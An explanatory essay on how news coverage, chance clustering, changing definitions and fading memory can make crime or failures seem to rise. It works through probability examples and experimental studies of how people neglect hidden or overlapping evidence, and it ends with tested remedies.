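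Suppose the fraud is rare and hits 10,000 adults in each of two years. In the first year, the news covers one case in 100, which makes 100 stories. Early in the second year, a fraudster empties a famous footballer's account, reporters look for other victims, and coverage rises to one case in 25, which makes 400 stories. Anyone counting the stories would think the fraud had quadrupled, although the number of victims hasn't changed.

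How strongly the 400 stories suggest an increase in cases depends on how likely coverage was to jump. Suppose, for simplicity, that cases either quadrupled or stayed level, and that the coverage rate also either quadrupled or stayed level. In an ordinary year, the woman might give a fourfold jump in coverage a 5% chance. Four times as many stories would then have a 95% chance if cases had quadrupled and a 5% chance if they hadn't, a likelihood ratio of 19. After the footballer, she might give a jump in coverage a 50% chance. Four times as many stories would then be equally likely whether or not cases had quadrupled, a ratio of 1.

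Even a correct count of cases can rise just because the population has grown, without any rise in the rate. When a US Senate committee predicted that murders would reach an all-time high in 1990, newspapers across the country put the prediction on the front page. The American Prospect pointed out that the population would also reach an all-time high that year. The projected murder rate was no higher than in most of the 1970s.

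### News waves and key events

In 1976, the New York media reported a seven-week wave of crimes against the elderly. The sociologist Mark Fishman compared the stories with police statistics in a 1978 study, which Berger, Free and Searles (2009) summarise in the textbook *Crime, Justice, and Society*. Crime had risen for people of all ages. The rise was steeper among the elderly for only some crimes, so nothing suggested that criminals were singling them out. Murders of elderly people made up 28% of the stories but less than 1% of the crimes against the elderly.

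National newspapers picked up the story, and the Harris polling organisation added a question about it. Most people in a national sample said such crimes were increasing where they lived, although according to Berger and colleagues they were not.

A wave like this can arise without dishonesty. Television news groups stories by theme, and once editors have a theme they can search a whole city for incidents that fit. The Society Pages' *Crime Sprees or Media Themes?* (2013) gives the example of a large arson followed in the bulletin by an accidental house fire across town, which might not have made the news on another night. Online, a New York tabloid linked its report of a family stabbed to death in Brooklyn to a "related" story whose only connection was another fatal stabbing. That story was about a football fan who had punched a woman after a game and turned out to have stabbed someone to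 death 20 years earlier.

Officials can encourage or stop a crime wave in the news. A police unit that protected the elderly was giving the reporter who broke the New York story details of muggings and complaining that it was understaffed. When reporters began covering a second theme, crime on the subway, the transit authority's police chief denied that there was any crime wave, senior officials called a news conference to say that the subway was safer than the streets, and the coverage never grew into a wave.

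In *The Impact of Key Events on the Presentation of Reality*, Kepplinger and Habermeier (1995) propose that after a striking "key event", news outlets report more often on past events of the same kind, give new ones more coverage, and make both look very similar to the key event. Readers get the impression that such events are becoming more frequent even if their number stays the same. They examined this using coverage of AIDS, earthquakes and truck accidents before and after three key events. Earthquakes are a particularly clean test because news coverage cannot cause them, whereas a much-reported crime may inspire imitators and so increase the number of crimes along with the coverage.

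Given their point about past events, an easy precaution is to sort a list by when each case happened, not when the article appeared. The Brooklyn stabbings and the football fan's crime would then be 20 years apart.

The largest well-documented wave of this kind concerned crime in general. In *Creating a Crime Wave*, Loo counted stories on the crime issue in four leading American newspapers. There were 22 in September 1993, 55 in October, 71 in November and 202 in August 1994. Serious crime was falling over this period, according to both police records and the national survey of victims. The share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 6% in June 1993 to 49% in January 1994.

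Loo argues that public concern about crime rose in response to news coverage. The three big newsmagazines ran four cover stories on crime in August 1993, as many as in the whole of 1992, and concern in the polls jumped the next month. The order of events supports this, though the count is of stories about crime as an issue, not stories about individual crimes. Part of the August 1994 peak came from heavy coverage of politicians' statements on crime.

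The magazines were also right about some things. *Newsweek*'s August cover was about teenage violence, and killings of people under 18 rose 11%, from 2,428 in 1992 to 2,697 in 1993. Loo replies that these killings had been climbing for seven years without affecting the polls, which is a good reason to think they didn't cause the sudden alarm. But someone who said in 1993 that more children were being killed would have been right, even though crime overall wasn't rising.

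News coverage can exaggerate a real increase as well as suggest one that didn't happen. In the mid-1980s, American newspapers repeated an estimate that serial killers committed about 4,000 murders a year, or 20% of all murders. The historian Philip Jenkins compiled cases from 1940 to 1990 and found that serial murder had increased significantly since the late 1960s, but accounted for no more than 2% to 3% of murders. His main sources were three newspapers, so growing interest in the subject could explain part of the increase he found.

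In *Fads in Fear*, Best (2021) lists dozens of American crime waves since 1980, from carjacking to road rage, most of which people have largely forgotten. For example, the media claimed there was a wave of school shootings in 1998 and 1999, when all the available statistics suggested that such shootings had declined during the decade. Best also cites criminologists who have found periods when crime did rise. He argues that crime and its coverage vary independently. A wave of news stories is therefore poor evidence that crime is rising, though it isn't evidence against a rise either.

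### The "war on police"

In 2015, many Americans believed that criminals were waging a war on the police. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay on cardiologists quotes AEI, a conservative think tank, arguing against this. A Google News search found 32,000 results for "war on cops" and 12,100 for "war on police", and 58% of likely voters in a poll said there was such a war, while 27% said there wasn't. AEI then checked a memorial website's annual count of officers killed in deliberate shootings. On those figures, 2015 was on track to be the safest year since 1887, except for 2013, which was slightly safer.

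The search results are hardly evidence of anything, because they count uses of a phrase, including uses by people who think the war is a myth. AEI's own article would have added to the total. The count of deaths is far better evidence, because an officer's violent death is almost always recorded and the number doesn't depend on how interested reporters are.

It still has weaknesses. "On track" means that AEI was projecting a full year from part of one. AEI also adjusted for growth by dividing by the country's population rather than by the number of police officers, who are the people at risk. Deaths are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because better body armour and better surgeons could bring deaths down while shootings went up, and a count of gun deaths leaves out officers who are run over on purpose.

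Small counts also vary by chance. If the underlying risk would produce an average of 40 deaths a year, the standard deviation is √40, or about six, so two equally dangerous years could have totals of 34 and 46. This matters most when comparing later years with 2013, because that was the safest year in more than a century and almost any year after it will look like a rise. One attack can also change the total a lot. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five officers in one evening, which adds five to a count of deaths but only one to a count of attacks.

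Alexander calculates that if police officers were murdered only as often as everyone else, the media would still have two such murders a week to cover. This looks too high. At the murder rate of the time, about 5 per 100,000 people a year, two murders a week would require about two million officers, and the United States had fewer than half that number. But one murder a week, or a little less, is still enough to supply a wave of news stories.

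The evidence available in 2015 was therefore clearly against a rise in killings of police officers, but it couldn't show what would happen next. It also didn't show that all of the 58% were mistaken. Some of them may have meant that people had become more hostile to the police, which is a different claim and needs different data.

### Chance clusters

Events can also bunch together without any change in either the cases or the coverage. Suppose some kind of accident happens once a month on average, and each accident is independent of the others. By the Poisson distribution, the chance that a particular month has four or more is 1.9%. Over ten years there are 120 months, and the chance that at least one of them has four or more is

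1 − (1 − 0.019)¹²⁰ ≈ 90%

When that month comes, people will reasonably notice that accidents are happening at four times the usual rate and start looking for the reason. There may be no reason beyond the separate causes of the four accidents. Gwern writes in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* that a freak accident may have a freak cause, and that rare events don't need a common cause.

Most people also watch for more than one kind of event. If there are 20 unrelated kinds, each averaging one a month, the chance that at least one kind will occur four or more times in a given month is 32%, and the chance that this will happen at least once in a year is 99%. Someone who follows the news and is ready to be alarmed by plane crashes, dog attacks, bridge collapses and so on will nearly always have seen a cluster of one of them.

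The strength of the evidence depends on how the month was chosen. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the accident rate has doubled to two a month. A month chosen in advance then has a 14.3% chance of four or more accidents, so seeing four or more favours the doubling by 7.5 to 1. Someone who instead searched ten years of records for a month that bad would be almost certain to find one under the doubled rate and 90% likely to find one under the ordinary rate, so finding one favours the doubling by only 1.1 to 1.

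The remedy is to leave out the month that raised the suspicion and count the accidents that follow. Over the next 12 months there should be about 12 if nothing has changed and 24 if the rate has doubled. A count of exactly 24 favours the doubling by about 100 to 1, and a count of exactly 12 favours no change by about 40 to 1. Someone who has to decide today whether to ground a fleet of aircraft can't wait a year. She may sensibly act on weak evidence when the stakes are high, as long as she recognises that it is weak.

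### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in November 2026 set off just this kind of search for a cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list seven in seven days:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft 365, including email | A hidden defect in a network fix |
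| November 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, grounding flights for over four hours | A malfunction |
| November 16 | United Airlines | A system outage |
| November 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | Sign-ins at the hotel chain Marriott | A technical issue |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

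The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The companies also said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft added that its outage did not stem from AI. The same article reports a cyberattack that breached an unclassified system at the CIA, but this wasn't an outage, so adding it to the list would mix two different kinds of event.

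Whether seven outages of this size in a week is surprising depends on how many an ordinary week has. If the outages are independent, the chance that at least one week in a year has seven or more is as follows.

| Average outages a week | Chance of a week with seven or more within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 83% |

We can't tell from the list alone whether the cluster is remarkable. A more careful count could easily raise the weekly average from one to three, because it's so unclear what counts as an outage. An airline grounded by its own computers clearly belongs on the list, but trouble signing in to a hotel's website may be there only because people were already talking about outages. In that case, ordinary weeks had more outages than anyone remembers.

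The one serious candidate for a partial common cause is the rush to patch PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, after AI helped find widespread security flaws in it in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems at the NSA had failed to restart after this patching, which fits the agency's own talk of maintenance. This explanation is also compatible with the administration's denial, if the denial is about attackers or a chain of failures, because hurried maintenance done for the same reason can break several unconnected systems. But it can't explain Microsoft's faulty fix, which the company had begun installing over the summer, before the PHP alert.

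Testing the idea would require a record of outages that goes back several years and uses the same definition throughout, to establish the ordinary rate. If the patch is causing outages, they should also be concentrated among organisations that use PHP, in the days after they installed it, which bad luck alone wouldn't explain. Failures that patching can't cause, such as cut cables, should stay at their usual level. Suppose that 10% of large organisations had just installed the patch, and that five of the seven outages were among them. The chance of five or more by luck would be about 1 in 5,700. That would be much stronger evidence than the fact that seven outages happened in a week.

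### A changing life and a fading memory

Personal experience has its own version of the coverage rate, since the woman may hear of more fraud than she used to just because she is older. Suppose fraudsters prefer people with savings, so that the fraud hits 0.2% of people in their twenties each year and 1% of people in their sixties, and these rates never change. If she always knows 500 people of about her own age, she will hear of one victim a year in her twenties and five a year in her sixties. Her experience is accurate, but the increase is due only to her friends growing older. To learn about the trend, she should compare people in their sixties now with people who were in their sixties when she was young.

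Other changes have the same effect. She may have moved to a city, taken a job at a bank, or had a child and begun to notice dangers to children. Once a friend has lost money, other friends may find it easier to tell her about their own losses. Forgetting also distorts the comparison. If she remembers every case from this year but only half of those from ten years ago, a constant rate will seem to have doubled.

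This may be part of why people so often think things are getting worse. In a 1730 pamphlet quoted by The Open University's *Interpreting the crime problem*, Daniel Defoe complained to the Lord Mayor of London that citizens were "no longer secure within their own Walls". Best counts three waves of alarm about youth gangs in the United States in the twentieth century. Each time, people had forgotten the earlier alarm or thought it quaint. The gangs of the 1950s, for example, had only switchblades and home-made guns. Berger and colleagues report that much of the public believes local crime is rising even when it is falling.

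Defoe may have been right about 1730, but people say things are getting worse in good times and bad. If they are about as likely to report a decline when there isn't one as when there is, the report has a likelihood ratio near 1. Specific memories are better evidence. If someone remembers that her street had two burglaries in 1990 and nine last year, we could at least check her claim against old newspapers or police files.

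### Definitions that widen

A label can come to cover more kinds of event without an announcement. Suppose reporters first used "safe account fraud" only for fraud by callers who pose as bank staff, and later also for fraud by callers who pose as the police or the tax office. If the original kind fell by 40%, from 10,000 cases to 6,000, while the other kinds stayed at 7,000, the total under the label would still rise by 30%, from 10,000 to 13,000.

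Something similar may have happened with "mass shooting" in the United States. Reason's *The Creation of a Crime Wave* discusses an analysis which found that the media's use of the phrase had grown faster than the number of shootings on any of the competing counts. The linguist Ben Zimmer called the term "nebulous" and said that journalists could use it as a catch-all. Reason adds that Mother Jones's widely used list tends to miss earlier incidents, which exaggerates the increase. Any list compiled by searching backwards can have this problem, because older cases are harder to find.

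People may also widen their definition of a problem as it becomes rarer. A fraud investigator who finds fewer clear cases each year may start flagging doubtful ones he would once have let pass, so that his yearly total stays level while fraud declines.

Official categories change more abruptly. According to Accountancy Age's *Lies, damn lies and statistics …*, ending the distinction between major and minor damage in 1977 added 200,000 vandalism crimes a year to the official total. The article also says that a campaign to make people aware of a crime will raise the recorded number, even if it is preventing some of those crimes. It adds that in 1900 offences that would now count as seriously violent were often recorded as simple assault or drunkenness. A change like the one in 1977 is easier to allow for than a slow change in what people think is worth reporting, because it has a date. If officials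 count one year under both the old rules and the new, the difference between the two totals shows how much of the jump is due to the rules.

### What to check, and in what order

It is best to fix the definition and the periods before looking at any numbers, because otherwise it is too easy to choose a starting year that favours the claim. If a count averages 40 a year and varies only by chance, the lowest of the last ten years will be about 30, and an ordinary year compared with that one shows a rise of a third. The American Prospect criticised an account of rising murder that mentioned only briefly that the national rate had been considerably lower in 1988 than in 1980. Both the recent rise and the longer fall were real, so an honest claim has to specify the years it compares and preferably include the ones in between.

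The next step is to look for a measure whose collection did not change. A survey that asks the same question in the same way each year is usually the best, because a steady bias distorts a comparison over time much less than an estimate of the level. With police figures, it helps to check whether recording practice changed. *The Impact of a Crime Wave* notes that the police find it nearly impossible to suppress crime but fairly easy to suppress *reported* crime, so a fall in the figures needs as much checking as a rise.

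If every measure has changed, the most serious cases are often still usable. *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* cites research on crime victims which consistently found that the seriousness of an offence most strongly influences whether people report it. Changes in willingness to report should therefore affect murder figures much less than vandalism figures. In the fraud example, the woman could limit her count to losses of more than £50,000, which hardly any victim would hide from the bank. She should adjust that threshold for inflation, or rising prices will push more cases over it every year. But serious cases can follow a different trend from the rest, as killings of children did in 1993 while crime as a whole was falling.

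Finally, it helps to compare whatever seems to be increasing with something similar that should not have changed. Stories about the new fraud rose from 100 to 400 after the footballer lost his money. Suppose that stories about an older card fraud rose from 100 to 300 over the same two years, while a survey found the same number of card fraud cases in both years. The number of stories per case of card fraud must have tripled. If it also tripled for the new fraud, cases of the new fraud rose by about a third, not fourfold. Even that rise is doubtful, because the footballer's case would have made reporters look harder for the new fraud than for the old one.

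## The mistakes people make in weighing cases

Correcting a count of 400 fraud stories for a jump in coverage takes one line of arithmetic, but the reader has to think of doing it. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people make such corrections. They usually show participants some cases and explain where the cases came from. Then they compare the participants' estimates with the right answer, or with the estimates of a group given the same information in a form that needs no correction.

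### Stories that should not count

In 1980, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett tested whether people consider how typical a case is. According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, the researchers gave people a vivid story about one person who abused the welfare system. They told some readers that this person was typical of welfare recipients and told others that the person was not. The story made attitudes to welfare less positive in both groups.

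An atypical welfare recipient is poor evidence about other recipients, so the label should have made a difference. But the experiment measured attitudes, and the story could have made readers more bothered by welfare abuse without making them think it was more common.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to guess what percentage of analysts' evaluations of an invented company were positive, and paid them for accuracy. Every percentage was equally likely at the outset. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short story that supported it. They then learned whether the verdict was about that company or a different one.

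A verdict about a different company should not have affected estimates, and on its own it moved them by only about 1 percentage point. With a story attached, it moved them by 4.2 points. This is about a quarter of the effect that a relevant verdict from one random analyst should have, which is 16.7 points, from 50% to either 67% or 33%.

The effect remained when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, so they had not simply overlooked it. It remained even when they knew before seeing the story that it was about another company. It disappeared when the researchers used more neutral stories, so the praise or criticism in the original stories seems to have caused it. When participants described the company aloud, their tone of voice reflected an irrelevant story about twice as strongly as it reflected an irrelevant verdict without a story. They were also more confident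 in their estimates after the stories, although those estimates were less accurate.

### Numbers that stayed hidden

A list of news stories can also mislead because the cases it leaves out can matter more than the ones it includes. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied this with a guessing game. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the participant had to estimate the average of the six. She saw one of them and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her all the other numbers on the side she had guessed. It added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before playing.

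In one round, participants who guessed "above 100" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers must both have been below 100, or the computer would have shown them. The possible numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones, and their estimates averaged 109.8. The 74 people who had to think of the hidden numbers for themselves gave an average estimate of 119.4.

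Enke scored each estimate on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Over eight rounds, the group with hidden numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the method of analysis. When Enke repeated the experiment with another 75 people, their average score was almost the same as the first group's (0.50 and 0.49).

These averages combine two kinds of people. About half of the participants followed a consistent rule from round to round. Of those, 87% either made exactly the right correction or ignored the hidden numbers, and very few consistently made part of the correction. If people read news lists in the same way, an audience that seems to overreact slightly may include some readers who discount the list properly and others who don't discount it at all.

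Enke's computer followed a fixed rule, but a person selecting evidence may adapt to the audience. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment based on an earlier model by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, the economists who compared the largest of several values with a random one. Some participants played researchers, who could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and others played evaluators, who decided whether to approve the result.

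The researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, being able to choose the sample should sometimes hurt the researcher, presumably because a wary evaluator discounts the result. In the experiment it always helped, which suggests that the evaluators didn't discount the result enough. Even so, evaluators who were neutral or leaned towards approval did better when the researcher could choose the sample, as the theory predicts, while those who leaned against approval did worse.

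### One source counted several times

If ten outlets print the same agency report, a reader has one piece of evidence, not ten. The exact rule comes from writing out the probability of two reports, e₁ and e₂, under a hypothesis h:

P(e₁ and e₂ | h) = P(e₁ | h) × P(e₂ | h and e₁)

The last factor is the chance of the second report if the hypothesis is true and the first report has appeared. If the first report doesn't change that chance under either hypothesis, the sources are independent given the hypothesis, and we can multiply their likelihood ratios. If the second outlet copies everything the first prints, the last factor is 1 under both hypotheses, so the copy adds no evidence.

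The condition "given the hypothesis" matters because good sources tend to agree. Two bank clerks who have never met are both more likely to call a fraud widespread if it is. Their reports are correlated only because both depend on the fraud rate, and that dependence makes them evidence about the rate. Multiplying gives the wrong result when one report would make the other more likely even if we already knew the rate.

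Suppose a clerk has a 60% chance of calling the fraud widespread if it is common and a 20% chance if it is rare, a likelihood ratio of 3. Three of the woman's colleagues each ask a clerk, and all three hear that it is widespread. If they asked three different clerks who had not discussed it with each other, the combined ratio is 27, and her probability that the fraud is common rises from 20% to 87%. If they all asked the same clerk, the ratio is still 3, and her probability rises only to 43%.

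She may not know which of these happened. Suppose she thinks that each of the last two colleagues had a 50% chance of asking the first colleague's clerk and otherwise asked a new one. Each of them then contributes a factor of

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.33

The combined ratio is 3 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 5.3, and her probability rises to 57%.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people notice this kind of overlap. Four computers each produced a noisy estimate of an unknown quantity. Participants saw the first computer's estimate directly and heard about the other three from intermediaries. For one group of 47 people, each intermediary simply passed on a computer's estimate. For another 47, each intermediary averaged that estimate with the first computer's. These are the rounded numbers from a round in which the true value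 was 46,422:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the group with separate estimates | 12,300 | 32,200 | 49,800 | 61,300 | 38,900 |
| Shown to the group with overlapping estimates | 12,300 | 22,300 | 31,100 | 36,800 | 25,600 |

Averaging the bottom row gives the first computer a weight of 62.5% instead of the correct 25%. Anyone in that group could recover the original estimates by doubling each intermediary's number and subtracting the first computer's. The median answer was about 38,900 with separate estimates and 32,000 with overlapping ones. The second figure is about halfway between the two averages.

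Enke and Zimmermann used a similar scale, on which 1 means ignoring the overlap completely. Over ten rounds, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping estimates and 0.05 with separate ones. A variant with 96 people and slightly different rules showed a smaller gap, 0.39 against 0.00.

In another experiment, the mistake persisted in a market, even though people who make it lose money to those who don't. The 288 participants bought and sold assets whose value was the unknown quantity. They had five minutes to think before each round, could see what others would pay, and learned the true value afterwards. Participants with overlapping estimates still had a median score of 0.69, and market prices were often too high or too low, in the direction expected from double counting.

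### What people remember the next day

Someone who weighs all the evidence correctly can still end up with the wrong view by forgetting part of it. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) told people about reviews of invented products. For one product, participants saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they read about a single randomly chosen review, such as a negative restaurant review with several sentences about stale fish and a rude waiter. Participants estimated the chance that a random review of each product was positive, both immediately and a day later.

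The numbers in these two examples should lead to about the same estimate. If every share of positive reviews is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate comes from adding one to the positive reviews and two to the total. That gives 5/15 for the statistic and 1/3 for the single bad review, which are equal. (The details about the fish could reasonably lower the second estimate, since other customers may have eaten it too.)

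On average, the statistics had more influence at first. A day later, their effect had shrunk by 73% and that of the stories by 32%. A statistic would therefore need more than 2.5 times the initial effect of a story to have the larger effect the next day.

In a 2022 version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues report that participants failed to recall statistics in 73% of cases and stories in 39%. Among people who correctly remembered what kind of information they had seen and whether it was good or bad, there was almost no difference between statistics and stories. Statistics lost their influence mainly because people forgot them altogether rather than remembering them vaguely.

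Forgetting depended partly on how much other information people had to keep apart. The gap between stories and statistics widened as the number of products rose from one to three to six. Stories also lost more of their influence when they resembled each other. Someone who reads a lot of news would presumably struggle to keep a dozen percentages apart, and might also confuse a dozen similar fraud stories.

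### Evidence that people do better

People sometimes prefer a statistic to a story. In *Anecdata* (2024), 57 seven-year-olds, 52 ten-year-olds and 65 university students helped a character choose between two solutions to a problem, such as two medicines. One solution came with somebody's account of how it had worked, and the other with a bar chart of results for 11 to 15 people, about four fifths of whom had succeeded. The seven-year-olds chose the solution with the chart 42% of the time, the ten-year-olds 60% and the students 75%. Even the seven-year-olds nearly always read the chart correctly, so confusion about it doesn't explain their preference for the story.

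The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people allow for selection. Those who chose the chart mostly gave reasons to do with numbers. One child pointed out that the story "was just one person". But if the storyteller had been a random patient, the choice would have been fairly close. The rule used for the reviews gives an estimated success rate of 67% for one success in one case and 77% for nine in 11. A better objection is that somebody may have picked the storyteller because the medicine worked, but this wasn't among the four types of reason that the researchers counted.

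*Anecdata* also summarises earlier studies of adults, which had mixed results on whether anecdotes or statistics persuade people more. A 1994 review of 19 experiments found that anecdotes were more persuasive in 13 and statistics in two, with no difference in four. Two later reviews concluded that statistics were more influential. A 2015 review found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while anecdotes had more effect on what people intended to do.

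Timing could explain some of the disagreement. If statistics have more influence at first but that influence fades faster, the result will depend on when researchers measure it. These reviews also measured persuasion, which isn't the same as error. A reader is right to change her mind because of a good survey, or because a single case disproves a claim.

People can also notice missing data without a hint. In *Censor Detection*, participants saw a sample and then built a picture of the population it came from. They filled in missing values when the sample was sparse or its shape didn't match their expectations. This ability may not help much with a list of 40 fraud victims, because nothing about the list looks incomplete.

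### Lack of skill or lack of attention

People may ignore missing cases because they can't work out the correction or because the cases never occur to them. Enke found strong evidence that the cases often don't occur to them. When asked for the likely average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% of participants answered correctly, so most knew how to estimate the hidden numbers in the game.

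In another version of the game, the computer drew eight numbers and hid four of them at random. This removed the selection problem, so a sensible participant would assume the hidden numbers averaged 100. If the four visible ones averaged 120, for example, the best estimate was 110. Many people still averaged only the visible numbers, and the distribution of scores was statistically indistinguishable from that in the original game. People ignored the hidden numbers even when no selection was involved, so their main difficulty was evidently not with the logic of selection.

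Harder arithmetic made the problem worse. Participants might see 130 four times in a simple version, or 150, 104, 148 and 114 in a more complex one, with two 70s hidden in both. The hidden numbers were equally easy to infer, but scores were 0.2 to 0.3 higher (further from the correct answer) in the complex version. People seem to have been too busy with the visible numbers to think about the hidden ones. A long and varied list of news stories might distract readers in the same way.

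Enke and Zimmermann likewise found that people could correct for some distortions but not others. When the intermediaries multiplied each separate estimate by 1.5, participants corrected for it almost perfectly. When machines instead added a known amount to each overlapping estimate, participants generally subtracted that amount but failed to correct for the overlap between the estimates.

Inattention can't explain all of these mistakes. Musolff and colleagues told participants plainly that a story was irrelevant, but the story still affected their estimates. Most of the average effect came from people who admitted that the story had influenced them, so knowing about the influence wasn't enough to undo it. About a third came from people who said it hadn't influenced them.

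The games also make the correction unusually easy, because Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show and the hidden numbers could take only three values. Someone who remembers to ask what a news list leaves out still has to guess what share of cases the news covers, and may guess badly.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The table shows how several remedies worked. Scores near 0 mean that people made the right correction.

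| Mistake | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring hidden numbers (Enke) | A one-line hint to think about the numbers not shown | Median score fell from 0.50 to 0.10, and the average from 0.50 to 0.30 |
| Ignoring hidden numbers (Enke) | Practice on six problems, with the true answers afterwards | No improvement |
| Double counting (Enke and Zimmermann) | A hint to think about what the intermediaries do | Median score of 0.09, against 0.68 without the hint |
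| Double counting (Enke and Zimmermann) | Advice to work out the average of the original estimates | Median score of 0.00 |
| Double counting (Enke and Zimmermann) | Three times the reward | Median score of 0.65 |
| Forgetting statistics (Graeber and colleagues) | A request to imagine a typical review | The statistic's effect lasted longer |
| Influence of irrelevant stories (Musolff and colleagues) | A more prominent correction | About the same effect as before |

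Hints worked much better than money or practice. The hint about the intermediaries did not explain how to solve the problem, but most people who saw it corrected nearly all of the error. Practice may have failed because people couldn't tell from the true answer what they had done wrong. Even a perfect estimate in Enke's game usually missed the true average by a few points, so participants could blame bad luck. In earlier experiments, Enke also showed participants two other people's answers to the same problem, but most participants stuck with their own.

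The hints came from someone who knew what was missing, a big advantage that newspaper readers don't have. The stranger with the fraud stories has no reason to give the woman a hint. Before she opens the links, she could write her own reminders, such as "How many people were not defrauded?" and "Do any of these stories come from the same report?" These might help, but that is only a guess based on the experiments, since the participants didn't have to remember to ask.

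The remedy for forgetting a statistic works by giving it some of the detail that makes stories memorable. Asking people to imagine a typical review did not change their first estimates, but it made the statistic more influential a day later. If the woman reads that 5 in 1,000 adults lost money to the fraud, she might picture a theatre with 1,000 seats and victims in five of them. Picturing only the five victims would leave out the 1,000, which is the number she most needs to remember.

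People also underestimate how much small samples vary, and training has had some success against this mistake. In *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022) gave 100 people from science and social science backgrounds a training task with plots of samples of different sizes. The participants became better at judging whether two samples came from the same population, but only 38% reported learning to wait for larger samples before answering.
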